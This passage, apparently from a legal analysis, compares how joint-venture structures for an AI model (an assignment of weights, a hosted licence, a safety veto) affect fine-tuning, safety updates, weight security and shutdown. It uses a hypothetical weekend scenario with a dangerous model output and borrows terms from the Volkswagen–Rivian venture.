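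A tied board vote is a different problem because it can happen without either owner breaking the agreement. Any rule for breaking a tie would normally be in the venture's company agreement, which the 2024 filing lists as an exhibit but does not reproduce. Either owner can buy out the other after certain events. Rivian's examples include signs of insolvency and a material breach after a change of control, but not an ordinary disagreement. Rivian warns investors that disputes could delay decisions and that the owners would have to negotiate any exit.

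Volkswagen and Rivian agreed in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and that either could seek an immediate court order without posting a bond. A similar clause in an AI venture would make it easier for the developer to get an emergency order. Delaware judges often accept such clauses, though they do not have to.

Dangerous faults are also hard to define. The agreement describes a "material defect" as persistent, widespread and reproducible, and includes defects that materially affect the safety or security of Rivian's vehicles. That definition would be too narrow for an AI model, which may give a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts and not repeat it when an engineer asks the same question.

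Other arrangements can shift control even when partners split votes equally. Volkswagen agreed to offer the venture a $1 billion loan in October 2026, secured by all of the venture's assets. If the venture drew the loan and failed to repay it, Volkswagen could claim those assets as a lender, regardless of its votes on the board. Rivian now relies on the venture to maintain some of its software, and warns that it may have limited control over how the venture fixes defects. An AI developer that moved its engineers into a venture could likewise have to wait for the venture to repair the developer's products.

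### A dangerous flaw on a Friday

Suppose the venture in the example with two equal owners is a Delaware corporation. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, the developer's engineers discover a phrasing that makes the model give practical help with biological weapons. About ten users a day are already getting such answers. The developer wants to stop the model, but the partner refuses because the model earns the venture about $550,000 a day. At 4 p.m. on Saturday, someone posts the phrasing online, and the number of dangerous answers rises to 1,000 a day. If nobody acts, users will have received about 2,000 dangerous answers by 4 p.m. on Monday.

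If the developer assigned the weights with no special terms, it has to persuade the venture's managers to stop the model. They refer the question to the board, whose rules require 24 hours' notice of a meeting. On Saturday evening the directors split three to three. On Sunday the developer's lawyers prepare a request for an emergency order, but their case is weak because the developer has no contractual right to enforce. The online post makes the danger harder to deny, so the partner may accept a filter. If the partner refuses, the model will probably still be running on Monday afternoon.

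If the developer licenses the model and hosts it, its engineers can take the model offline by 5 p.m. on Friday, before another user is likely to get a dangerous answer. The partner can ask a judge over the weekend to order the service restored. If the contract requires arbitration under the ICC's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has up to 15 days to decide, and the engineers may well have repaired the model by then. A 72-hour stop costs the venture about $1.6 million in earnings, and the partner bears half of that loss. The partner cannot prevent the stop, but it can claim damages if the stop breached the contract.

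If a developer assigns a model to the venture but keeps a safety veto, the veto's effect depends on its wording and on who can carry it out. Suppose the developer can send a written warning that obliges the venture to stop the model within an hour, and the venture may restart it after 72 hours unless an independent supervisor extends the stop. If the partner's managers ignore the warning, the model keeps running unless someone else can stop it.

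If the supervisor runs the key server and the current key expires at noon on Saturday, the supervisor can refuse to renew it. Users will have received about eight dangerous answers by then. If the veto is only a contract term, the developer has to go to court, where it at least has a promise to enforce. But even if a judge orders a stop by noon on Sunday and the managers obey at once, users will have received about 840 dangerous answers.

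The partner also needs protection against false alarms. The agreement could make the developer pay the partner's $0.8 million share of the lost earnings if an expert later finds that the developer had no reasonable basis for its warning. If the developer had to pay for every honest mistake, its engineers might hesitate to report a danger they were unsure about.

The table shows who would hold each of the four powers under these arrangements.

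| Power | Assignment with no special terms | Licence with hosted access | Assignment with a safety veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The venture decides | The developer decides what to allow | The venture decides, but needs consent to release a new version if the veto covers releases |
| Safety updates | The venture decides, and a tied board can block an update | The developer can install them at once | The venture installs them; the veto can keep a faulty version offline but cannot produce a repair |
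| Weight security | The venture protects its copy, and the developer any copy it keeps | The developer | The venture, but it needs consent to move the weights if the veto covers transfers |
| Shutdown | The venture's managers or a board majority; the model probably still runs on Monday | The developer, within an hour, though a court could order it to restore the service | The developer can demand a stop; the supervisor can enforce it by Saturday noon with the key, and otherwise a court must |
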